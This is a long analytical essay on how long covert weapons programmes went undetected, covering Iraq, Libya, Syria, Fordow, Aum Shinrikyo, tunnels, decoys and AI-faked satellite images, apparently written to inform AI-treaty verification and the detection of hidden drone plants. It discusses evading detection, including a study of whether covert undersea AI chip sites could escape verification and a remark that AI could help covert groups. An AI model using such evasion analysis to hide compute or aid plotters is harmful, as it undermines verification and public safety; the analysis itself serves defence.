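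A Yugoslav state company designed and built Tarmiya between 1986 and 1990 under a contract worth over $100 million. Iraq told the company's engineers that the site would make heavy military equipment using machine tools that needed a lot of electricity, which explained the power lines without mentioning uranium. The engineers drew the plans in an Iraqi office and couldn't take them away, and they couldn't enter a group of buildings after handing it over. They noticed that their Iraqi supervisor often had to consult somebody else, and wrongly concluded that this was another company, probably West European, that was supplying the technology.

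International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s, but they had no right to enter undeclared buildings. When the coalition began bombing in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's survey of the Gulf War. Inspectors later found more than 20. Their breakthrough on the magnets came in June 1991, after an Iraqi defector had described the method to American officials. At a military base near Falluja, inspectors photographed lorries driving away with the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

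### Gsponer's clue

André Gsponer disputes that this came as a surprise. In 1979, as a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, he learned that Iraq was interested in building an industrial-scale electromagnetic separation plant. He left high-energy physics partly because of this and tried, with limited success, to warn arms-control specialists about the military uses of accelerator technology. Gsponer and Hurni also point out that President George H. W. Bush named Iraq's "nuclear bomb potential" as a target two hours after the air attacks began. They ask how the US government could have known so much beforehand and still called the discoveries a failure of intelligence, and whether the supposed failure helped justify the use of force.

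The clue was real, but Gsponer learned of it two years before Iraq committed to the method. Physicists worldwide used similar magnets for ordinary research, so an Iraqi asking about them at CERN would not have seemed very suspicious. Bush's remark is weaker evidence, because a government can know that a country wants a bomb without knowing how or where it is making the uranium. If the United States had secretly known Tarmiya's purpose, it would be strange for it to have started a war against Iraq's nuclear programme with only two nuclear targets.

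Still, Gsponer makes a good case that specialists dismissed the method too readily. Iraq bought over 5,600 tonnes of soft iron from six European companies during the 1980s, and nobody seems to have connected the orders. An intelligence agency that had kept Gsponer's report on file could later have checked it against those purchases.

### The false alarm of 2003

By the early 2000s, American analysts had good reason to think Iraq could hide a large programme from them. In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March. *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, by Bowen, Dover and Goodman, calls the invasion a costly war fought officially on erroneous grounds.

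The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led body of more than a thousand people, searched the country after the invasion and published its main report in September 2004. It found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had also destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991. Because it did so in secret, it later couldn't prove that the weapons were gone, and analysts took the gaps in its records as a sign of concealment.

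Some of the mistakes came from purchase records. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, although specialists at the US Department of Energy said they were better suited to artillery rockets. The Survey Group later concluded that they were for rockets. Purchase records alone couldn't establish what Iraq's orders were for. Many analysts rejected a true explanation in 2002, after suppliers had accepted false ones in the 1980s.

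In the 2002 estimate, analysts also judged that Iraq was developing small uncrewed aircraft that were probably meant to deliver biological weapons and might even threaten the United States. The US Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, arguing that the aircraft's small size suggested reconnaissance. The aircraft did exist, but investigators later found that he was right about their purpose.

Officially correcting the estimate took nearly two years, even with an army in control of the country. A company wrongly accused of building a secret force could presumably clear its name faster by inviting inspectors in. But a government that had recently made such an accusation wrongly might hesitate to make another.

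### Libya's medicines and centrifuges

Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, in the mid-1980s, with help from the West German company Imhausen-Chemie. Libya said the plant made medicines. The United States publicly accused Libya in 1988, roughly three years after construction began. West Germany's government initially disputed the American evidence, but a German court convicted the company's head in 1990.

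Libya gave up its unconventional weapons in December 2003 and the following year declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, a blister agent, which it had made at Rabta. The Americans had correctly identified the plant but estimated that it had produced up to 100 tonnes of blister and nerve agents. The declaration omitted mustard-filled artillery shells that Muammar Gaddafi had kept back, which the new authorities reported after rebels overthrew him in 2011. A government's disclosure of its own programme is therefore weaker evidence than a search by its successor.

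The nuclear programme was harder to detect because Libya planned to buy most of it ready-made. From 1997 Libya dealt with the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani centrifuge expert who had also supplied North Korea. British and American intelligence services penetrated the network. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence says that by April 2000 Britain's joint intelligence assessments mentioned sales of enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya. Detection therefore took about three years, which is short for a nuclear programme.

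Israel missed the purchases, though it had at least as much reason to worry about a Libyan bomb. Bowen and colleagues attribute British and American success in detecting them to intelligence on the suppliers. Libya had few scientists who could design a centrifuge, so an agency looking only for local expertise might have concluded that it was no threat, even though a supplier was willing to sell it the whole plant.

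In October 2003, British and American officials arranged to stop the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge equipment to Libya. Gaddafi's government was already negotiating over its weapons. Bowen and colleagues say intelligence helped to "accelerate and cement" Gaddafi's decision to give them up, which seems more plausible than the popular account that the seizure alone changed his mind.

In the more than three years since the British assessment, the two governments had learned how the network operated, but Khan had gone on selling. The delay did little harm in Libya, where inspectors found much of the equipment still in crates. A US commission on weapons intelligence reported in 2005 that American agencies had judged Libya's nuclear purchases accurately but had been less successful in judging how well Libya could use them.

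### How Israel found the Syrian reactor

The failure to detect Libya's program led Israel to review what it knew about every nearby country. INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, by the former head of Israeli military intelligence Amos Yadlin and David Siman-Tov, says a special team then raised the possibility of a reactor near the Euphrates. Until then, Syria had been a lower priority because Israel had little information about it and was more concerned about Iran.

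US officials said North Korean and Syrian officials began discussing a reactor as early as 1997, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, said his agency had known of nuclear cooperation between the two countries since the late 1990s. But that knowledge didn't reveal where to look. Construction at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert, began in about 2001, and a disguised outer structure hid the reactor's distinctive shape.

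Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) describes how Mohammed Suleiman, an aide to President Bashar al-Assad, ran Syria's most sensitive weapons projects outside the normal defence structure. He distrusted electronic communications and had motorcycle couriers carry plans in wax-sealed envelopes. Even senior commanders were not told about the reactor, and technicians sent to the site knew only their own part of the work. Yadlin recalled that in 2006 Israel knew perhaps 5 or 6 per cent of what there was to know about Syria's nuclear activity and its links with North Korea.

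The breakthrough came in early March 2007, when agents of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's civilian atomic energy commission, while he was at a meeting of the IAEA's board. In less than an hour they copied files from his computer, including photographs taken inside the building in Syria. This account comes from the journalist David Makovsky, as retold by Al Majalla, and other Israeli accounts describe further operations in Europe. The head of the Mossad showed the material to Israel's prime minister on 8 March. A week later, the US embassy in Damascus was still reporting that Suleiman's activities were "not widely known".

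In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Hayden gave satellites more credit. He said the CIA had already marked the building as suspicious on images when a foreign partner's report first identified it as a reactor. He thought the CIA would soon have worked this out anyway, because that spring workers laid pipes to the Euphrates for a massive cooling system. His analysts also tested other explanations, such as a power station or a water treatment plant, but none fitted.

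Hayden may be right about the pipes, but they appeared when the reactor was nearly finished. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the site and later found Kangson, said he was inherently suspicious of such flattering accounts. He also wondered whether Syria would conclude that North Korean help had exposed the project while providing little that Syria couldn't have got more discreetly elsewhere. That help may have prompted the initial suspicion, but the photographs came from a Syrian.

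Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, six months after the break-in. According to Al Majalla, Israeli military intelligence thought the reactor was about two months from starting. INSS rejects the charge of an intelligence failure, arguing that Israel found the reactor before it was running. Yadlin was defending his own service, but the argument is reasonable. The reactor would still have needed time to produce plutonium, and Syria would have needed a plant to separate it and a weapon to put it in. Drones in a warehouse require no such steps, so detecting them six years after work began would almost certainly be too late.

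Open-source investigators didn't find the reactor before it was bombed and, as at Kangson, needed someone to tell them where to look. The Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the site afterwards, in October, and only cautiously supported the idea that it had been a reactor, according to NTI.

### The effect of the Iraq error

The false alarm over Iraq affected how American officials handled Syria. According to INSS, the CIA had been "burned" by its mistake and was cautious, although the United States and Israel agreed on the facts and shared all their information. President George W. Bush chose diplomacy over an attack, partly because the United States was already fighting two wars and Syria was much closer to Israel.

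The caution lasted after the bombing. In April 2008 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was good reason to believe the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. But Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence had formally expressed only "low confidence" that the site played a role in a Syrian nuclear programme. The officials presumably meant a weapons programme, since they called the building a reactor at the same briefing. Nobody had publicly identified the reactor's fuel or a plant to separate the plutonium.

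Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and obstructed the investigation. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but could not make further progress for more than a decade.

### What Syria disclosed in 2026

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government agreed to cooperate. The IAEA had already collected samples at three related locations that year. One contained particles of processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*. On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency about a site that inspectors had never seen, and they visited it in August.

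Inspectors in Syria found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to a confidential IAEA report cited in Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). The report confirmed that Al Kibar had been a reactor under construction and that Syria had made its fuel at a domestic plant. Excavation exposed cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that the agency linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities", the separation of plutonium from used fuel. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the reactor was "almost completed", according to Zappei and Colborne's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

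The disclosure supports the 2007 identification and suggests that the "low confidence" of 2008 was too low. The missing fuel and separation plant had been fair reasons for doubt, but Syria had made the fuel and was planning the plant. Analysts at 38 North later made a similar mistake about the missing uranium cylinders at Kangson.

In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Syria might have about 50 tonnes of uranium metal, close to the 55 tonnes of rods that inspectors eventually found, but nobody outside had publicly shown where it was. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had closely monitored one suspected store, known as "Site 99", for about two years, so their intelligence services may have known before the inspectors did. Although the reactor was one of the world's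 most closely studied secret reactors, inspectors did not get to its fuel until 19 years after the bombing.

The agency's board ended its finding of non-compliance against Syria on 9 September 2026 without objection from any member (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*), but some questions remain open. Britain still asked in its statement to the board where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). Grossi said the board hadn't asked him to look further into the North Korean connection. The Institute complained that the full extent of the project was still unknown, and it may remain unknown if nobody has a mandate to investigate.

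### Lags, sources and the wider record

The table shows the time from the start of each activity until an outside government or inspectors first identified it correctly. The start dates for Rabta and the Syrian reactor are approximate, and the start date for the fuel is the latest plausible one.

| Activity | Began | Identified | Detection lag | Decisive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 1981 | June 1991 | about 10 years | A defector, then inspectors |
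| Libya's chemical plant at Rabta | about 1985 | by 1988 | about 3 years | US intelligence, mostly unpublished |
| Libya's centrifuge purchases | 1997 | 2000, as a suspicion | about 3 years | Intelligence on the Khan network |
| Syria's reactor | about 2001 | March 2007 | about 6 years | Photographs copied from a computer |
| Location of Syria's reactor fuel | by 2007 | July 2026 | about 19 years | The new government's letter |

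Satellite images helped in several of these cases, but a person or a stolen file usually provided the decisive evidence. Libya's centrifuges were detected quickly partly because their supplier, Khan, had other customers, so the British and Americans could learn about Libya by watching him. They could not have done this if Libya had made its own machines.

Five memorable cases can't show how often intelligence agencies get things wrong. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) compares US estimates of many countries' nuclear programmes with what those countries went on to do. It finds that the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. Bowen and colleagues, introducing the journal issue that carried this study and two related ones, write that the United States was more often wrong than right in predicting when a country might develop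 a nuclear capability. The errors had several causes and arose at every stage, from finding sources to presenting conclusions to politicians.

This finding concerns how well analysts predicted when a country would get a bomb, rather than whether they detected its programme. An estimate that a country will have a bomb in five years counts as wrong if the country takes eight, even if analysts knew about the programme all along. The estimates also mostly concern countries already under suspicion, so they are better evidence of how well analysts monitor suspects than of how well they find new ones. For nuclear weapons, an error of two or three years often still leaves time to act, but it would not in a one-year drone buildup.

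## Underground plants, camouflage and fake images

Syria disguised its reactor with a false outer structure, which worked until agents copied photographs taken inside. A deliberately disguised site like this is harder to detect than the ordinary-looking halls at Kangson and Alabuga. But disguising a site takes time, and a builder trying to finish before others can detect the work and respond may lose more from the delay than it gains from the extra secrecy.

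### What a tunnel leaves on the surface

A plant inside a mountain has no roof to photograph, but building it means removing a lot of rock. An experienced producer would need roughly 36,000 square metres of floor to make 10,000 drones in a year. To fit that underground with ceilings 6 metres high, plotters would have to dig out 216,000 cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up perhaps half as much space again, so they would have about 324,000 cubic metres to haul away. That is 32,400 lorry loads of 10 cubic metres each, or 89 a day for a year, compared with the one or two lorries a day that the finished plant would need. Piled 5 metres deep, the rock would cover six and a half hectares.

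Fresh spoil usually differs in colour from the ground around it, so an analyst can spot it by comparing two images. Tunnel entrances need level ground and a road that lorries can climb. The people and machines inside need air and electricity, which usually means ventilation shafts and a power line.

Finding a tunnel doesn't show what it is for, because armies dig tunnels to store ammunition and missiles, and mining and hydroelectric companies dig them too. Analysts may notice a tunnel within months and still not know its purpose years later.

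### Fordow

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base near the city of Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant on 25 September 2009. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), the three countries' intelligence services had been looking for such a plant for several years. Inspectors were already watching Iran's first enrichment plant, at Natanz, so the obvious way to make bomb material was to build a second plant in secret.

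This search succeeded, which is rare. The searchers had a good idea of what they were looking for and which country it was in. Officials told Fox News that spy satellites had shown telltale digging, although other intelligence also helped.

Finding the tunnels near Qom was much easier than working out what they were for. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) thought the site in images from 2004 and 2005 was probably just one of Iran's many military tunnels. ISIS (2009) found no new burst of construction in an image from 10 June 2006. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* concludes that work on the plant itself began between January 2006 and June 2007. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) says construction resumed in 2006. Together with the June image, this makes the second half of 2006 the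 most likely start date. Iran told the agency that work began in the second half of 2007.

The news agency Inter Press Service, in a report sceptical of the official account, said a US official had conceded that American intelligence first saw construction consistent with an enrichment plant in early 2009. That was about two and a half years after work on the plant probably began, and about seven years after the first tunnelling. The White House said it had known about the "facility" for several years, which leaves unclear whether it had known what was in the tunnel or only that the tunnel existed.

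The governments had kept quiet while they built their case. A US government briefing paper, *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, says it took time to reach a more definitive judgment about the site's purpose. A British official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* compared the process to staking out a building where you know something is wrong but have to wait for the evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* says the governments had planned to reveal the plant early in any talks with Iran. But Iran discovered that the plant was no longer secret and wrote to the IAEA on 21 September, which forced the governments to act sooner.

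Inspectors visited in late October and found pipes and mountings for about 3,000 centrifuges but no centrifuges. Iran said it planned to start operating the plant in 2011, so the plant had been exposed before it was ready, despite being inside a mountain. The White House argued that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to make commercial fuel but could produce enough uranium for a bomb or two a year.

Building Fordow underground made it much harder to destroy. Iran began enriching uranium there around the start of 2012 and, apart from a pause under the 2015 nuclear agreement, continued until the United States bombed the site on 22 June 2025, almost 16 years after the announcement. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said the bombs were aimed at two ventilation shafts, which Iran had tried to cover with concrete a few days earlier. American analysts had been studying those shafts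 since 2009.

### Iran's tunnels in 2025 and 2026

Images taken after the bombing showed holes above Fordow but not the condition of the centrifuges below. Analysts had the same difficulty at Esfahan, where Iran converts uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. ISIS reported two tunnel entrances there in 2005, and the next year it published an image of a new one with mounds of earth beside it (ISIS, 2006). Two decades later, the IAEA believed these tunnels held about half of Iran's 440 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium. It could not check, because Iran had not let inspectors back in since the June attacks.

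By February 2026, commercial images showed that Iran had buried the Esfahan entrances under soil. Iran may have wanted to protect the uranium from bombs or a commando raid, or to make it harder to see whether anyone was moving it. Analysts could at least watch for signs that someone had dug the entrances out again.

Iran began digging at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in about 2020 and first said it would assemble centrifuges there. Images from 2025 showed stronger entrances and a new security wall. Some analysts suspected an enrichment plant, but Iran refused to tell the IAEA what it was building. After five years of good images, analysts knew that the site was large and deep, but not what it was for.

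### The cost of going underground

Digging an underground plant is slow. A tunnel 10 metres wide would have to be 3.6 kilometres long to provide 36,000 square metres of floor. A crew that advanced 4 metres a day would need 900 days to dig it. Ten crews working on separate sections could finish in 90 days, but they would produce 360 lorryloads of spoil a day, and ten times as many tunnellers would know about the site.

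Germany used concentration camp prisoners to move missile production underground quickly during the Second World War. After British bombers attacked its rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, it moved production of the V-2 missile to the Mittelwerk, a factory inside a hill near Nordhausen. A state company had been digging tunnels there for a fuel depot since 1936, so much of the space already existed. The SS forced prisoners to extend the tunnels and build the missiles, and made many of them live underground for months. The factory delivered its first few missiles around the end of 1943 but did not reach a steady output of about 600 a month until September 1944. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps, which supplied the factory and other projects nearby, and roughly 20,000 of them died.

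As at Fordow, the rock around the Mittelwerk protected it better against attack than against detection. Allied intelligence had located the plant by late 1944, but bombing never stopped it, and it kept working until shortly before American troops arrived in April 1945.

Replacing tunnellers with robots could reduce the number of witnesses, but the digging would still produce the same amount of spoil. That is partly why Fire Point, the Ukrainian drone maker, stayed above ground.

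Hiding equipment under the sea has similar drawbacks. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a secret site with 100,000 AI chips on the seabed. Its builders could manage power and cooling, but not repairs. When Meta trained an AI model on 16,384 chips on land, failures interrupted the work about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour, and nobody could easily reach the broken parts. Teague and colleagues thought a thermal satellite would probably miss the finished site unless the water was shallow and calm. But the builders would need large pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make, and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. The researchers concluded that an underground or disguised site on land was more likely.

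### What ground sensors add

Ground sensors can detect some of what satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that geophysical methods are already used to find underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for policing AI, and this was the only one that included geophysical methods.

One method is to measure gravity, which is very slightly weaker above a tunnel because rock is missing. For a long tunnel, the drop directly overhead is:

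drop in gravity = 2π × G × rock density × (tunnel radius)² ÷ depth

G is the gravitational constant, and the depth is measured to the centre of the tunnel. For a tunnel 10 metres across and 80 metres down in ordinary rock, gravity falls by about 36 parts in a billion. A good field instrument can detect a change of about 5 parts in a billion. But lifting the instrument by 12 centimetres would have the same effect as the tunnel, and a steep hillside or a change in the rock could have a much larger one. The signal falls by half 80 metres to either side of the tunnel, so a surveyor would have to carry the instrument across the builder's land.

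Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, have a longer range. They can pick up blasting, drilling and sometimes heavy machinery, but so much else shakes the ground that small signals are easy to miss. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, stations around the world recorded the explosions on 11 May but not the two on 13 May, which India said were equivalent to several hundred tonnes of TNT. India may have exaggerated their size, but a tunnelling crew sets off far less explosive at a time. A local station would record the crew's blasts along with those from every quarry in the area.

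Ground sensors are much better for confirming a suspicion than for searching, as South Korea's hunt for North Korean tunnels under the border shows. A defector had warned of a tunnel near Panmunjom, so South Korean engineers drilled boreholes in the area and waited. In June 1978 they detected an underground explosion, but it took them another four months to locate the tunnel and dig into it. They succeeded because they had a tip and only a short stretch of border to cover. Without either, they would have had to place sensors across a whole country.

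### India's 1998 nuclear tests

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 took the United States by surprise, even though American analysts knew the test site, at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. In December 1995 they had seen India preparing a test there. The US ambassador showed Indian officials satellite evidence, and India didn't go ahead. But the evidence also gave India a good idea of what the Americans were looking for.

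In 1998 Indian engineers prepared for nuclear tests largely at night and returned equipment to its usual place before morning. Scientists wore army uniforms, and workers covered cables with sand. Very few officials knew about the plan. The Indian government took office in March and carried out the tests less than eight weeks later. The US government learned of them from India's announcement. Press accounts say that a satellite photographed the final preparations hours beforehand, but nobody examined the image in time. An official review led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, criticised analysts for assuming that Indian politicians would see the consequences of testing as Americans did.

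This is the clearest case of camouflage succeeding, and it hardly delayed India. But India had dug the main shafts years earlier and had to hide only a few weeks of activity, which is much easier than hiding the construction of a factory. Plotters who already had drones in a warehouse would similarly have to hide only their preparations to use them. Even analysts who knew about the warehouse might miss the last few days of preparation.

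### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Decoys are meant to make an observer see weapons that aren't there. During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces put out dummy tanks and guns. NATO pilots usually flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and they attacked some of the decoys.

The two sides never agreed on the results. NATO reviewed 181 claimed hits on tanks that September and accepted 93 of them. Of the others, it could not confirm 60, judged 19 to be repeat hits on tanks already counted, and attributed nine to decoys. The Yugoslav army said it had lost 13 tanks. NATO's investigators on the ground had found only 26 wrecks, 12 of which were self-propelled guns, and NATO argued that the Serbs had removed many others.

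By NATO's own count, decoys account for only 5 per cent of the claimed hits in Kosovo, although people often cite the war as a triumph for decoys. The true share may be higher, since the Serbs could have removed wrecked decoys as well as wrecked equipment. Most of the dispute is about whether the missing wrecks ever existed, and neither side was neutral.

The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A US diplomat told the paper that Russia had claimed to destroy more launchers than the United States had sent. Russia has used decoys too, including the imitation drones counted in some estimates of Alabuga's output.

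A pilot or missile crew may have only minutes to decide whether a target is real, while an analyst can watch a suspected factory for months to see whether lorries come and go. A covert builder could put up fake plants to waste inspectors' time, but ordinary factories already cause plenty of false alarms.

### AI-made satellite images

A decoy can now be an image instead of a physical object. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses the possibility of using AI-made pictures of rocket launchers instead of dummies, and of secretly inserting synthetic satellite images into an opponent's supply of imagery. The fakes that have spread so far were mostly on social media.

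During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures of what it said was a destroyed American radar in Qatar. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), the "before" picture was a Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain from a year earlier, and AI had added the damage to the "after" picture. An AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out that cars stood in exactly the same places in both. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that a detection tool also found Google's hidden watermark for AI-made images. The post had over 950,000 views. Genuine satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the base in Bahrain.

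Other fakes were cruder. One account posed as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-analysis company, and posted a picture of a burning refinery in Qatar with the same plume of smoke copied several times. Another picture supposedly showed a painted outline of an aircraft in Iran that American and Israeli jets had bombed, but the decoy itself was probably invented. After the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people shared an image that supposedly showed bomb damage at Srinagar airport. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that an analyst had compared it with clear images from several other days and found no change.

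On 30 July 2026 Google made fake satellite images very easy to create by adding a tool to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) used it to make an image of Iran's main oil-export island on fire. Matt Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, used it to put a fake missile silo next to a real one. Google withdrew the tool on 31 July.

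### How well software spots fakes

Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, trained two kinds of image classifier on a collection of about 138,000 real and fake satellite images and tested them on a held-out 5 per cent. A vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image, classified 95.11 per cent of the test images correctly. A convolutional network, which starts from small neighbouring patches, classified 87.02 per cent correctly. The convolutional network sometimes misclassified real pictures of deserts as fake, which matters because Iran and India have put secret sites in deserts.

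These figures are probably too optimistic for real use, because older types of image generator made most of the fakes and the test images came from the same two collections as the training images. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, tested five detectors on less familiar material. The table shows the four that did best on familiar images.

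| Detector | Familiar generators and image sources | New generators | New generators and new image sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |

Detectors trained on the collection that supplied most of Yerzhanuly's images did much worse. They scored between 54 and 77 per cent on the new images, where guessing would score 50.

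Even 95 per cent accuracy isn't enough to screen images in bulk, because false alarms would far outnumber the fakes detected. If ten images in 10,000 were fake, only about one in 50 flagged images would actually be fake. Searches for hidden factories have the same problem.

### Whom a fake can fool

Professional analysts have a better defence because they can get another picture. They usually buy images directly from the company that owns the satellite, with a record of when and from what angle each was taken. They can also order an image of the same place from a competitor or look through older ones. To hide a factory from such an analyst, a forger would have to alter several companies' archives consistently, including images taken during construction. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to show that pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger were fake.

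This defence is weaker when there are no other pictures. Planet Labs delayed its sharp images of the Middle East by two weeks during the war, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Economist, so outsiders had little to compare the fakes with. A small workshop may appear in only one image sharp enough to be useful, and a journalist who gets that image from a source may be unable to buy another. Copies of one altered file can also look like independent confirmation.

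Korda thinks fake images are unlikely to start wars or affect military targeting by themselves, but could mislead the public and devalue the work of image analysts. That seems right, and the damage to trust may help a covert builder more than any single fake would. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) similarly warn that AI lets every side replace documented facts about war crimes with lasting doubt. A company accused of running a drone plant could also claim that a genuine photograph was fake. Intelligence agencies wouldn't believe it, but legislators and voters might hesitate for a few weeks, which would lengthen the response lag.

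### Time gained and time lost

Digging probably slows a builder more than it delays detection. Iran began enriching uranium at the Fordow plant more than five years after work there likely started, and Western governments had identified the plant less than halfway through that period. North Korea put Kangson in an ordinary building beside a road, and the public didn't learn about it for about 17 years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Iran was watched more closely and the record leaves out any tunnels that nobody has found. But a builder who wanted 10,000 drones within a year would have little reason to spend much of that year digging.

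Disguise and camouflage are better value. A plausible cover product, an existing building or a few weeks of night work can delay detection by months or years and costs very little. Fake images cost even less, but they are more likely to delay a response than to prevent detection.

Building under rock also helps mainly by delaying the response once a plant is discovered. It kept Iran's Fordow enrichment plant running for years after the site became public. Plotters inside the country they wanted to seize would gain less from it, because police could enter with a warrant.

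## Workshops run by armed groups and foreign agents under surveillance

Police who have the power to search a hidden weapons plant may still search it too late. In November 1994, a Japanese police laboratory found traces of nerve agent in soil taken from next to a building owned by the religious group Aum Shinrikyo. The police took four months to go in, and the group attacked the Tokyo subway two days before the planned raid.

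Aum is the closest known case to a private organisation secretly arming itself in a peaceful democracy. Armed groups in Gaza, Iraq, Syria and Myanmar have made many more weapons, but mostly where the opposing government's police couldn't go. In June 2025 Ukraine and Israel used smaller forces that their agents had hidden inside hostile countries.

### What Aum Shinrikyo built

In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the group's weapons programmes with the help of former leaders, some of them on death row. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, opened a small yoga studio in 1984 and had about 4,000 followers by the end of 1989. He and 24 followers stood for parliament in February 1990, and all lost. Danzig and colleagues think the defeat confirmed his view that ordinary people weren't worth saving. He ordered his deputies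 to obtain a biological weapon, and when that work failed they put more effort into chemical weapons.

In November 1993, Aum followers began building a plant to make the nerve agent sarin in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. They had nearly completed it by late December 1994, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice. About 100 people helped build and run the plant, which had a planned output of 70 tonnes. From June 1994 to January 1995, followers also made many parts for a planned 1,000 copies of a Russian automatic rifle. Aum could easily afford this. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its original assets at $1 billion and noted that it had bought a Russian helicopter.

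The plant never worked properly. In their first edition, Danzig and colleagues thought it had produced a little sarin, but after more interviews they concluded that all of Aum's sarin came from laboratories, which made enough for two large attacks. In June 1994 followers released sarin in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges hearing a case against Aum, and killed eight people. The attack on five Tokyo trains on 20 March 1995 killed 14 and injured more than 6,000.

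Aum could kill people in public places, but it could not realistically have taken over Japan. A thousand rifles would have armed only a battalion or two, and the army would almost certainly have fought back.

Secrecy also made Aum less competent. To protect the secret, its leaders kept the work among themselves, which cut them off from people with the right skills. For example, a virus specialist ran the work on bacteria, which failed repeatedly. Capable AI could ease this problem by giving members of a future group expert help without another person learning of the plan. Aum had no such help, but its doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, believed it would have managed mass production within a few more years.

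### Why the police waited

The police had reasons to look closely at Aum as early as 1989. Families complained that it was kidnapping and assaulting recruits. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families, along with his wife and baby son. The killers left an Aum badge behind, but the police didn't visit the group until 16 days after the murders.

Tokyo's government had recognised Aum as a religious corporation only that August. It had refused because of the parents' complaints, but gave way after followers confronted officials and threatened to sue the governor. Recognition brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Danzig and colleagues say that Japan gave religious organisations wide latitude, and that its police were fragmented and not very worried about terrorism. Aum had also accused Sakamoto of religious persecution,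 so any officer who searched its buildings and found nothing could expect the same accusation.

Neighbours smelled Aum's weapons work before anyone identified it. In June 1993 about 100 people in a Tokyo district complained of fumes from a building linked to the group. Danzig and colleagues say that when such complaints brought the police, followers stopped work and dismantled the equipment. Investigators learned only after the subway attack that the fumes came from an attempt to spread anthrax. In July 1994 a strong smell spread around Kamikuishiki. Police went to the site but did not pursue the matter after Aum refused to let them in.

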